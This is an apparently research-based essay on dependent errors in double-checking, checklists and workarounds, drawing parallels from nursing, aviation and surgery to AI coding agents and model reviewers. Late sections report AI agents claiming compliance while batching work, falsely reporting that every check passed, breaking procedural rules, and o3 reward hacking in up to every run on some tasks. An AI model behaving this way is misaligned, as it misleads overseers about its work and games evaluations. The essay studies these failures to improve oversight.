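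## Studies of double-checking and common-cause failure

A second checker may notice an error that the person or agent who made it overlooked. Two nurses check some drug doses, two radiologists read the same mammogram, and one AI agent may review another's code. If each of two checkers misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. A third such checker would reduce this to 0.1%. But the second checker may miss an error for the same reason as the first. If that always happens, 10% of errors still get through, and the second check adds work without catching any more of them.

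### Five levels of dependence

Swain and Guttmann allowed for this in THERP. Their *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* defines five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the chance that a second action fails once the first has failed. In these equations, N is the chance that the second action would fail if it did not depend on the first. The table gives the results for two checkers who each miss 10% of errors when working independently.

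| Dependence | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | With N = 0.1 | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

An analyst chooses a level by judging how closely the two actions are related in function, place and time. All five equations have the form a + (1 − a)N, where the degree of dependence, a, is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%.

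Dependence between two checkers increases the rate at which both miss an error by the largest factor when each checker rarely misses one. If each misses an error with probability N = 0.001, independent checkers both miss one error in a million. With low dependence, they both miss 51 in a million.

Yang and Park (2026) say in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the three intermediate values of *a* have no documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park estimated *a* from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of steps ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level.

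These estimates are probably too high. Each one depends on one or two trials, out of 12 to 16, in which a student failed both steps. Yang and Park also set N at 0.001, the standard SPAR-H value for an action, although the students failed the first step of a pair 6% to 33% of the time. If the students would have failed the second step about as often whether or not they had failed the first, much of the apparent dependence disappears.

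### The beta factor

Engineers have the same problem with machines. A plant may have two identical pumps so that one can fail safely, but a flood, a bad batch of seals or a single maintenance error can disable both. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The simplest way to estimate it uses the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its twin. If each pump fails with probability q, then

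P(both fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

With q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the probability that both pumps fail is about one in 10,000, compared with one in a million for independent pumps. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. Better pumps reduce that term only in proportion to q, and a third identical pump doesn't reduce it at all. To lower β, engineers put the pumps in separate rooms, buy them from different makers or have different crews maintain them.

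THERP's equations give nearly the same result as the beta-factor model. If each checker alone would miss an error with probability N, the probability that both miss it is aN + (1 − a)N², where a reflects how dependent the second checker is on the first. When N is small, a corresponds to β.

### Programs that failed together

In the late 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote. The method assumes that the programs fail independently.

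Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million test cases each. The versions were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on the same case much more often than independence predicts. Their conclusion, as quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle, rejects the independence model at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem. Some proponents of multiversion programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

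The programmers had worked separately, so something else must have linked their errors. One possible link is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two checkers never communicate, and each misses 2% of the errors in easy cases and 82% in hard ones. If one error in ten is in a hard case, each checker misses 10% of all errors, and 6.8% get past both. That is more than THERP's high level of dependence would give.

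The results from the 27 programs show that nobody can calculate the benefit of extra versions by multiplying failure rates. Extra versions can still help, since two programs that sometimes fail together can do so less often than either fails alone. Measuring the benefit directly is no easier when the required reliability is extreme. NASA's Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at that level. By the 3/n rule, for example, showing that joint failures happen less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a joint failure.

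N-version programming was mostly used in safety-critical systems because writing extra versions was expensive. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people are starting to generate many versions from one specification. Versions written by the same model have more in common than the 27 programs did.

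### Double-checks on hospital wards

Nurses are supposed to make some double-checks independently, with the second nurse working out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In practice, the first nurse often says something like "that's five milligrams, isn't it?", which researchers call a primed check.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, is the largest observational study here. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of them. Nurses made an independent check on 36 (1.0%) and a primed check on 3,296 (92.5%), and skipped or did not complete the check on the rest. Checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

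Where policy required a check, checking had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the data fit anything from a moderate benefit to a slight harm. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to tell whether those work. When nurses checked without being required to, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have checked more attentively because they saw a reason to, or they may be more careful in general.

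Other evidence is no clearer. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies of very uneven quality, ten of them observational. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a review that found too little evidence that double-checking is better than single-checking, partly because most comparative studies did not assess whether the checks were independent.

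Nurses can also check the step that contains an error and still miss it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that double-checks could have stopped before the drug reached the patient but did not. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step together and missed the error.

### Less effort in second place

People may also put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this with a search for rare targets in images resembling mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other. Second inspectors searched for significantly less time than first inspectors when they could see what the first had marked,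 but Cymek found no loafing when they couldn't. In both experiments, pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

Cymek also reviews an earlier experiment on checking documents. The second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was very reliable, but not when the first reader was unreliable. If people treat agents the same way, they will review agents' work less carefully as the agents become more reliable.

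Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and missed five near the end. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time searching and looked at nearly the whole board, so the students in the robot group probably paid less attention to what they saw.

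Students missed 16% of the five defects when working alone and 34% when working after the robot, so a is roughly (0.34 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or 21%. Because the experimenters chose which defects the robot missed, this figure reflects reduced attention rather than defects that were hard for both robot and student. If the checks had been independent, an average of 0.8 of the 96 defects would have gotten past both. The actual average was 1.7, still far fewer than the about 15 that a student alone would miss at a 16% miss rate.

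### A model reviewing its own work

An agent that reviews its work in the same session still has its earlier errors in context, along with all the reasoning built on them. This resembles a primed check, in which the checker sees the earlier answer, except that the agent also sees the whole argument for the wrong answer.

A new session of the same model starts without the first session's reasoning but has the same training and blind spots, so an ambiguous sentence in the request that misled the first session may well mislead the second. Checking with a new session should therefore help most with errors that vary between runs, such as those behind the changing outcomes that Rabanser and colleagues saw in repeated attempts, and least with errors the model makes every time.

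Using a different model removes more of the shared causes of error, which probably explains why mixed monitors beat copies of one monitor in the experiment that Chen and colleagues cite. The benefit depends on how much the models' errors differ.

### Different models with the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In one, from the HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In the other set, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

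This agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong and ignores how often that happens, so it differs from the dependence in THERP's equations. A reviewer that would give a different wrong answer can still notice the disagreement, so the chance that an error goes unnoticed is roughly the chance that both models are wrong multiplied by the chance that their wrong answers match.

Shared mistakes affect how models judge each other. Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the key for scoring other models. This overrated less accurate models, because the key accepted their wrong answers whenever the strong model had made the same mistake. The effect was often largest for models from the same company as the strong model. The key also underrated models more accurate than the strong model by marking correct answers wrong.

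Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that allows for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Raw agreement is a poor measure of how similar two models are, because two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions even if they were unrelated. Goel and colleagues use a similarity score that is 0 for models that agree only as much as their accuracy predicts. They had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice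 version (51% against 41%).

They also grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. They found that errors were more alike in the more accurate groups, and they call this a concern for AI oversight because better models' errors are also harder for people to find. They haven't established the cause, but question difficulty explained little of the trend.

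According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions. If each model had been wrong half the time and their errors were independent, all 37 would fail the same question about once in 137 billion questions. A few of the 160 questions may have faulty answer keys, in which case the models agreed on a correct answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark paper from October 2026, suggests that the problem persists. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Fifteen models with 80% accuracy and independent errors would reach over 99% by voting. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is partly luck, since 15 guesses at a multiple-choice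 question will often include the right option.

Except for the one on judging free-text answers, these studies rely mainly on short questions with fixed options. A reviewer of an agent's work can open files, rerun code and ask what is missing, and can sometimes spot a flaw in a solution it couldn't have produced. The figures are a reason to doubt that a second model adds much, but they don't establish a value of a for code review.

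### People and models as partners

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that people and models make different enough errors to work well together. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, which tests whether models recognize laboratory hazards. The benchmark's developers consider current models unsafe because none passes 70% accuracy. Radpour objects that a model that finds 70% of hazards is useful if it catches ones that people miss. Radpour reasons that people get tired, stop seeing familiar dangers and fail to notice things outside the task they are focused on, while models have none of these weaknesses.

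Radpour's table of projected reliability multiplies the two checkers' miss rates, so a person who misses 20% of hazards and a model that misses 30% would together miss 6%. This assumes zero dependence between them. THERP's equations give the combined miss rate at other levels of dependence by adjusting the second checker's miss rate, so the result depends on who checks second.

| Dependence | Model checks the person's work | Person checks the model's work |
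|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Low | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| Moderate | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| High | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| Complete | 20.0% | 30.0% |

In the bottom right cell, the person accepts the model's judgment, and the pair does worse than the person alone. With the 21% estimated from the circuit boards, a person checking the model's work would bring the total miss rate to about 11%. This would still nearly halve the person's misses, but the gain would be about 9 percentage points instead of the projected 14.

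Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to the model, and therefore suggests using the model as an auditor. But the largest projected gain, 35 points, is for a tired person on a night shift who misses half the hazards. Tired people may be more inclined to accept the model's output, so independent errors are least plausible in that case. The paper also cites clinical studies in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. About 55% of the errors remained, whereas in Radpour's table the model misses only 30% or 40% of the hazards the person misses.

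Models don't tire, so they are good at catching people's lapses of attention. They may be worse at catching misconceptions, because they learn from text that people wrote. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that image classifiers trained on more data made more humanlike errors, so the difference between human and model errors that Radpour relies on may also be shrinking.

### Making a check more independent

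The simplest way to make a second check more independent is to hide the first checker's answer. Cymek's second inspectors put in full effort when they couldn't see earlier marks, although blind checking also produced more false alarms than solo work. For agents, the equivalent is to start the reviewer in a fresh context with the original request and the finished work, but without the first agent's reasoning or its report that everything passed. The reviewer may then question choices the first agent had good reasons for, and someone has to settle those disagreements.

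A second check helps more when it draws on different evidence than when it only adds another opinion. If a nurse checks the dose against the patient's weight and her colleague checks it against the label, a smudged label can't mislead both. An agent's reviewer could query the database to see whether a refund went through, rather than read the agent's statement that it did. Yang and Park's simulator data hint at the same effect, since dependence was lower between steps that used different parts of the screen, but their estimates are too rough to quantify it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also recommends grounding models in sources, or using better models, instead of relying on consensus.

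Executable tests have an advantage over any reviewing model because a program that runs the code and compares the output shares no training with the agent that wrote it. But if that agent also writes the tests and has misunderstood the request, it will write tests that its wrong code passes, much as 27 programmers working from one specification would all implement a mistake in it. Tests are most independent when someone else writes them from the original request, preferably before the agent begins.

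Developers can also measure a, the degree of dependence, for a particular author and reviewer, which is much harder with nurses. They need the reviewer's miss rates on the author's real errors and on comparable errors from an unrelated source. Suppose the reviewer approves 90 of the author's 200 faulty results, and 10% of similar faulty results written by people. Then a is (0.45 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 39%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the two sets match, since the reviewer may miss more of the author's errors simply because they are harder to see.

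## Trials of checklists and written procedures

A checklist, like a second checker, can catch omissions. It is a written list of steps that people confirm one by one at a fixed point in a job. The list shows what is left to do, so nobody has to remember it. Going through it makes people stop when they would otherwise carry on. An empty box also makes a missed step visible, even if skipping the step left no other sign. If the man looking after the cat had looked at the chart after his phone call on Tuesday, he would have seen from the empty box that the cat hadn't had its tablet.

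### Surgical checklists

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for operating rooms. Staff go through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Among other things, they confirm who the patient is and where to operate, count the sponges, and introduce themselves to one another.

The strongest evidence comes from a trial that Arvid Haugen and colleagues published in 2015. Five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist in random order over ten months. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, some groups use the new method while others still use the old one, so researchers can separate its effect from improvements that were happening anyway. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but the drop could be due to chance. Five specialties are too few for a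 random order to balance all their differences, and the staff knew when they were using the checklist.

In 2013, Alexander Arriaga and colleagues tested checklists for operating-room crises, such as cardiac arrest, in a simulator. Seventeen teams handled 106 crises, about half with checklists and half from memory. Teams missed 6% of the key steps with the checklists and 23% without them. This is the most direct evidence that a list prevents omissions, although a simulator can't show whether more patients would survive.

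Two larger studies compared results before and after hospitals introduced the World Health Organization's checklist. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 on eight hospitals in eight countries. David Urbach and colleagues reported in 2014 on 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had required hospitals to report their checklist use publicly.

| Study | Design | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
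| Haugen and colleagues | Random order of introduction | 19.9% → 11.5% | 1.6% → 1.0% (may be chance) |
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after | 11.0% → 7.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after | 3.9% → 3.8% (may be chance) | 0.71% → 0.65% (may be chance) |

As in the I-PASS study of hospital handoffs, other changes in the same period may have affected both before-and-after results. The eight hospitals had also chosen to take part, and having researchers collect data on site may itself have made staff more careful.

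Checklists may still have had a modest benefit in Ontario. With more than 100,000 operations in each period, the data fit anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which rules out a halving like the one in the eight hospitals. Ontario's starting death rate was also less than half that of the eight hospitals, so there were fewer deaths to prevent.

The two studies also provide different evidence of actual use. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, so practice changed, though many patients still missed at least one measure. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but a completed form doesn't show that staff did the checks. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an accompanying editorial that staff had probably not really used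 it. The randomized trial supports the view that the checklist reduces complications when staff use it, but the effect of mandating it remains unclear.

### How pilots go through a list

Airline pilots have used checklists for decades, so their habits show what happens when a list becomes routine. For a 2010 NASA report, Dismukes and Benjamin Berman watched crews from the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights. Pilots sometimes left out items, recited the list from memory instead of reading it, or began it at a busy moment when something was likely to interrupt them. They also said an item was set without looking at it.

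Dismukes and Berman attribute most of these departures to the way practised people work. A pilot who has given the same answer thousands of times can give it automatically, and the item usually is set. In Reason's terms, going through the checklist has become a skill-based routine, so it is vulnerable to the slips and lapses it is meant to catch.

### Plans, to-do lists and notes

The closest counterpart to a checklist for agents is a to-do list that the agent keeps while it works. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one in which each task is marked "todo", "doing" or "done", and the software allows only one "doing" task at a time.

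Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested a list of this kind by switching it on and off in an otherwise identical scaffold. With the list on, the scaffold prompted the model for a plan before its first action and then added the current plan to the model's input at every step. They ran four models on two sets of programming tasks. The weaker models solved more tasks with the list because they kept going long enough to attempt a change to the code, but their runs cost more. The stronger models solved about as many tasks either way, and the list mainly made their runs cheaper by reducing repeated checks after an edit.

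They also tested a scaffold that removed old tool results from the context but stored them where the model could fetch them. Models rarely did so, and they solved no more tasks than when the scaffold discarded the results. An agent has to think to fetch a note at the right moment, so a plan that appears at every step is probably a safer aid than one stored in a file.

The ten-day project that Nijkamp and colleagues describe avoids this problem. The scaffold did not let a session end until the agent had updated a file on the state of the work, and each new session started with the agent reading that file. They ran no comparison without the file.

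Some developers also store agents' plans alongside their code. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that these plans most often list the steps, the files to change, and how to test the result. Whether the plans improve the agents' work is still unknown.

### Instruction files

Many code repositories contain a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells agents how to work there, for example which command runs the tests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on the same tasks with and without such a file. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on 300 tasks from popular repositories and by 2 points on 138 tasks from less well-known ones. On the less well-known repositories, files written by the repositories' developers raised the success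 rate by 2.4 points. All three differences could be due to chance. The model-written files increased costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents followed the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned the tool uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. Descriptions of how a repository is organized didn't help them find the relevant files sooner.

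Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller test with agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on up to 17 tasks. The agents worked without a context file, with the whole file in view, or with a set of reference pages they could consult. Success rates ranged from 53% to 59%, with no significant differences. Khatri calculated that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks, so a moderate effect is still possible. Khatri also examined the near misses and found that the agents mostly failed because they wrote faulty code or chose the wrong design, and that no instruction file could have supplied what they lacked.

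In one repository, the instruction file did supply a useful warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Anthropic's agent ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it. This pattern comes from a handful of tasks, and Khatri found it only after looking for explanations, but it suggests that instruction files should contain facts an agent can't easily discover.

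### Packaged skills

In research on AI agents, a skill is a package of instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts and examples, that an agent loads when the skill seems relevant. Two large benchmarks gave different results on how much skills help.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks from eight fields. Skills chosen by experts raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. Success fell on 13 of the tasks, but by at most 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so some of these losses are probably due to chance.

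*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering, each on ten jobs with four combinations of model and scaffold. With the skills, the average share of checks the agents passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly and two did significant harm, but 98 tests at the 5% level would produce about five such results by chance. Two of the effects look real because they went the same way in all four combinations. A skill for a configuration library raised the share of checks passed by 17.7 percentage points, and one for asynchronous Python code lowered it by 17.0.

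Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so their 16.6-point gain applies to tasks where skills were already known to matter. Their gains were also smaller in software engineering (11.6 points) than in natural science (28.8), perhaps because models have seen more software work in training. Han and colleagues tested only software tasks and included skills whether or not they made a difference.

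Han and colleagues conclude that a skill helps when it supplies a step the agent would otherwise leave out. In one case, agents had to install software before running a project's tests. OpenAI's Codex with a small model installed it in four of ten jobs without the relevant skill and in all ten with the skill, and its scores rose sharply. The other three combinations of agent and model already installed it in nine or ten of the ten jobs, and the skill made no consistent difference for them. A surgical checklist likewise can't do much for a team that already takes every step.

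This also explains why a skill's value may not carry over from one agent to another. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that on 37% of tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and scaffold and hurt others. Some of these reversals are probably noise, because small effects easily change sign between runs.

In Li and colleagues' data, gains also varied with the length of the skill. Short and standard-length skills raised scores by 19.0 and 21.5 points, while comprehensive ones raised them by 0.7. The comprehensive skills may have come with harder tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Agents that wrote their own skills before starting scored 8 to 12 points lower than they did without skills, partly because some of what they wrote was confidently wrong.

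### Following a procedure that doesn't fit

People can follow written instructions exactly and still fail when the instructions don't fit the situation. If a note says to crush a tablet into the cat's food every evening, a person who keeps following it after the cat stops eating leaves the drug in the bowl. AI agents make the same error. In one of Han and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to add four files to a folder called "ci". Its skill contained a template for this kind of file, but the template's first line gave a different folder. The agent copied that line with the rest, and its work failed 14 of 16 checks. Without the skill, it passed all 16.

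Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, compared runs of the same task with different skills or none, and confirmed 125 failures that they attribute to a skill. Only 2 came from a skill that did not apply to the task. In 86, the skill was on the right topic, but the agent got a required element wrong, left it out, or used up its budget on the skill's procedure. In one of these, the task required four kinds of adjustable setting, but the skill's example showed three and the agent built only those. Dong and colleagues conclude that agents often mistake a skill's examples, defaults and templates for requirements of the task.

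Another 182 runs succeeded but cost much more than a comparable run. The most common reason, in 67 of them, was excessive checking, such as rerunning every test after a small change because the skill's list required it.

These numbers don't show how often skills cause harm, because Dong and colleagues searched for failures. In 87 of the 125 cases, the successful run had a different skill, so only 38 cases show an agent doing better with no skill. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents' results vary between identical attempts, so a failure paired with a success can be due to chance. Attributing the failures to skills therefore depends on Dong and colleagues' reading of the transcripts.

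In the folder example, the agent had the right instruction in its context the whole time, but followed a more detailed instruction that conflicted with it. A person who follows a familiar procedure too far, by contrast, has often stopped noticing the details of the case. Dong and colleagues recommend that skills clearly separate requirements from examples.

### Steps reported as done

An agent doesn't get bored with a checklist or hurry to finish a shift, and the agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests carried out extra steps that a busy programmer might have skipped. But a model can report that it has done a step when it hasn't, much as a pilot can respond to a checklist item from habit without checking it.

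Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked six models to open a set of files one at a time, without scripts or helper agents. None did so in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction in all ten of its sessions, then processed the files in a batch each time. When Shin removed the tools that made batching possible, compliance rose to about 75%. Shin attributes the behaviour to training that rewards what a model writes but not what it does. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

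An agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it followed a procedure. Nine people who saw only the models' replies recognized none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. An agent can also break a procedure and still get a good result. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), agents broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of 58 customer service runs with a perfect score. Some violations were minor, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. False reports of checks are more serious. *AgentLens* (2026) summarizes 32 reviews of coding agents' work. At least 10 noted problems with checking, including claims that every check had passed when some had failed or the tools for them were missing.

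Ontario's reports of high checklist use are weak evidence that people completed the steps, because a tick records only what someone says they did. An agent's scaffold can tick the box itself when the log shows that the step happened.

The scaffold can also enforce a rule, rather than leaving the model to apply it. In Nijkamp and colleagues' project, an agent that was supposed to watch a running job until it ended stopped early. The same problem happened again after the rule was added to the instructions of every such agent. The scaffold then blocked these agents from stopping while a job was still running, and the problem didn't recur, though this was only one case.

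## Field studies of workarounds, violations and adaptation

Procedures and checklists help only when people follow them, and experienced people often depart from them on purpose. Some safety researchers see these departures as violations that gradually use up a system's margin of safety. Others see them as adjustments that keep work going when a procedure doesn't fit. Evidence on both sides comes largely from watching people at work. AI agents also break rules to finish tasks, so the disagreement applies to them too.

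### Why people break rules

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason describes three common kinds of violation.

- A routine violation is a habitual shortcut, usually around a rule that seems pointless and that nobody enforces. The man looking after the cat fills in the whole chart every Sunday.
- An optimizing violation serves some aim other than the job, such as fun. He tries to throw the tablet into the bowl from the doorway.
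- A necessary violation happens when conditions make the rule impossible or very hard to follow. The note tells him to crush the tablet, but he can't find anything to crush it with, so he breaks it into four.

These violations need different remedies. If the neighbour explained why the chart matters, the man might stop filling it in early, but an explanation would not help him crush the tablet.

Rasmussen argued in 1997 that ordinary pressures push work toward accidents even when nobody intends to take a risk. He described three boundaries around any job, beyond which the organization loses too much money, the staff have more work than they can manage, or accidents happen. Managers steer away from the financial boundary and staff look for easier ways of working, and both pressures tend to move the work toward the third, the safety boundary. People get daily feedback about cost and effort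 but very little about safety, because other safeguards absorb most errors. If skipping a check causes harm once in 1,000 times, a person who skips it on each of 240 working days still has a 79% chance of a year without harm. Rasmussen recommended making the safety boundary visible and teaching people to cope near it, rather than only writing more rules.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in its booster rockets. They analyzed the damage, judged it acceptable and kept flying. Each safe return made the next case of damage look normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, but by the 3/n rule, this means only that the chance of losing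 a shuttle was probably below about 12% per flight.

Vaughan also found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Their standard of acceptable damage had shifted, so an auditor looking only for violations could have missed the problem.

### Barcodes on hospital wards

Many hospitals use barcodes to prevent drug errors. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug package, and a computer checks that the patient, drug, dose, time and way of giving the drug are right. In 2008, Ross Koppel and colleagues documented 15 kinds of workaround that nurses used with these systems and 31 causes, figures that *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* also reports. For example, nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts and carried several patients' pre-scanned drugs on one cart.

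A patient's barcode attached to a cart scans correctly whichever patient is in the bed, so the nurse can record a check that would never catch a wrong patient. Koppel and colleagues found that the causes of workarounds included chewed or soaked wristbands, smudged drug labels, flat batteries and unreliable wireless connections. In Reason's terms, many of these workarounds were necessary violations. For example, a nurse with an unreadable wristband had to choose between scanning it and giving the drug on time.

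Later reviews report similar causes. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies, reports that interruptions, incomplete documentation and poor fit with clinical work can easily undermine the benefits of scanning. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* also lists equipment failures and time pressure, and cites a study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as one. Reported errors can therefore fall without any improvement in care.

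Whether workarounds harm patients is harder to establish. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* uses data from four Dutch hospitals, where observers watched nurses between 2014 and 2016 without revealing what they were looking for. Willem van der Veen and colleagues reported the main results from these data in 2018. Nurses used at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 drug administrations (63%), and the odds of an error were about three times as high in those cases. But more than three quarters of the errors were missed doses, and it isn't obvious how skipping a scan would make a nurse miss a dose. Short staffing or a disorganized ward could cause both workarounds and missed doses.

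### Adjustments that keep work safe

Resilience engineering, which Erik Hollnagel, David Woods, Richard Cook and others developed in the early 2000s, starts from the observation that procedures never cover everything. Hollnagel distinguishes work as imagined by the people who write procedures from work as done. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Cook, an anaesthetist, argued that complex systems always contain faults and run anyway because the people in them keep adjusting. On this view, the same adjustments produce both successes and failures, so investigators who study only accidents see a misleading sample of the adjustments.

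Adaptive capacity is the ability to keep working when something happens that the plans don't cover. Hollnagel divides it into four abilities, which the cat's carer could show as follows.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Respond to what happens | When the cat stops eating, he stops giving the drug and rings the vet |
| Monitor what might become a problem | He checks how much the cat drinks |
| Learn from experience | After the missed dose, he starts opening the white box before he opens the tin |
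| Anticipate later needs | He counts the tablets on Thursday, before the pharmacy closes for the weekend |

Some of these actions break the neighbour's instructions. A carer who followed the note exactly would keep putting the drug in a bowl the cat ignores.

Computer operations depend on similar adjustments. In *STELLA* (2017), Woods, Cook and engineers from several technology companies studied outages in large software systems. Each engineer's understanding of the system was incomplete and partly out of date, and no procedure described the failure they faced. They repaired the system by combining what they knew and testing their guesses.

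Lisanne Bainbridge explained in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* why automation can weaken this capacity. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave operators with the hardest parts, along with watching for rare failures, which people do badly. Operators also get less practice at the routine work, so they are less prepared to take over when the machine fails.

### Whether the resilience view can be tested

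Critics object that resilience engineering is hard to test. An observer can call the same departure from procedure an adaptation if the outcome is good and a violation if it is bad. Accident counts also leave out the departures that prevented harm. Leveson argued in 2020 that Hollnagel's account of traditional safety engineering misrepresents it, because safety engineers have long studied how systems work normally as well as how they fail.

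Resilience engineers reply that they observe ordinary work before anyone knows how it will turn out, which reduces hindsight bias. Hollnagel also devised a questionnaire that rates an organization on the four abilities and can be used before an accident. Some claims can be tested too. For example, the 2013 meta-analysis that Wickens draws on supports Bainbridge's argument.

The general claim that people's adjustments usually make systems safer has weaker support. Testing it would require comparing each departure from procedure with what would have happened if the person had followed it. The Dutch study compares administrations with and without workarounds, but a nurse whose scanner is broken can't scan properly, so her alternative to a workaround may be a late dose rather than a correct one. In a better test, reviewers would judge each workaround by what the nurse knew at the time, without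 knowing the outcome. The questionnaire would also need to predict which organizations later have fewer accidents.

### How often agents take shortcuts

AI researchers use the term reward hacking for an agent's attempts to get a high score without doing the task as intended. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on METR's main set of software tasks. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one of those problems, o3 reward hacked in every run.

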